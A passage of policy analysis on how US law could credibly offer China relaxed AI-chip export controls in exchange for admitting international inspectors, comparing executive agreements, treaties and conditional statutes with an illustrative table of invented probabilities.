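A statutory ban on chip exports makes it easier for Washington to refuse Beijing, because lobbyists and a friendly cabinet secretary can no longer get exports approved. But Washington also can't promise as easily to ease the ban, since Congress would have to vote for it.

To compare the two effects using the earlier example, suppose Beijing accepts the agency first, at a loss of 3, and then receives relaxed controls worth 5 with probability *r*. If it refuses the agency, it still receives them with probability *u*. The expected value of accepting is 5*r* - 3 and that of refusing is 5*u*, so Beijing should accept only if *r* is more than 60 percentage points above *u*. The probabilities below are invented.

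| Legal position | Chance of relief with the agency (*r*) | Chance without it (*u*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president decides | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Congress bans the sales | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Congress bans the sales until China admits inspectors | 80% | 5% | 75 points |

Beijing would accept only in the last case. An unconditional ban ends its hope of getting the chips without giving anything in return, but it also ends most of its hope of getting them through a trade.

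Trump could sign an executive agreement without a vote in Congress, and a successor could withdraw from it without one. In 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen", as Trump did three years later. The risk to Beijing grows as a president's term runs out. Suppose relaxed controls are worth 1 to Beijing in each of five years, Beijing needs an expected total of 3 to justify participating, and Trump keeps the deal until he leaves office in January 2029. If the deal began in January 2027, Beijing would break even with a two-thirds chance that the next president ended it on taking office. If it began a year later, Beijing would break even with a one-half chance.

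A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but that gives limited protection against a later president withdrawing. George W. Bush left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. A treaty probably would not make BIS issue licences either, unless Congress also passed a law to implement it. A treaty would be more useful for any limits the United States itself had to accept. A 1961 law requires a treaty or new legislation before the government can agree to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, and that requirement might cover a ceiling on military AI training.

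A statute with conditions would be the most binding option. Congress could order BIS to approve a stated class of chips within, for example, 60 days, for as long as inspectors had the access China had promised. A new president who disliked the arrangement would have to show a breach or persuade Congress to repeal the law. The president could still try to block the sales under emergency powers, so the statute would also need to limit those powers.

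Much would depend on who certified that China was complying. If the president did, Beijing would remember that it waited until 1998 for American reactors because no president would sign the required certificate. If the agency did, many in Congress would object to letting an international body decide what America exports. As a compromise, the agency could report on compliance, and licences would continue unless the president published evidence of a breach within a fixed time. The law should also lift the restrictions automatically when China meets the terms. Congress kept the Jackson-Vanik trade restrictions in force against Russia until 2012, about two decades after Moscow had stopped restricting emigration.

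Such a law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and in December 2026 Congress was moving in the opposite direction. The 18-month Blackwell ban offers a possible opening, because lawmakers will have to decide what follows it. Before Beijing had agreed to anything, they could renew the ban with an exception for countries that admit inspectors, so that Beijing could see in American law what it would receive for admitting them.
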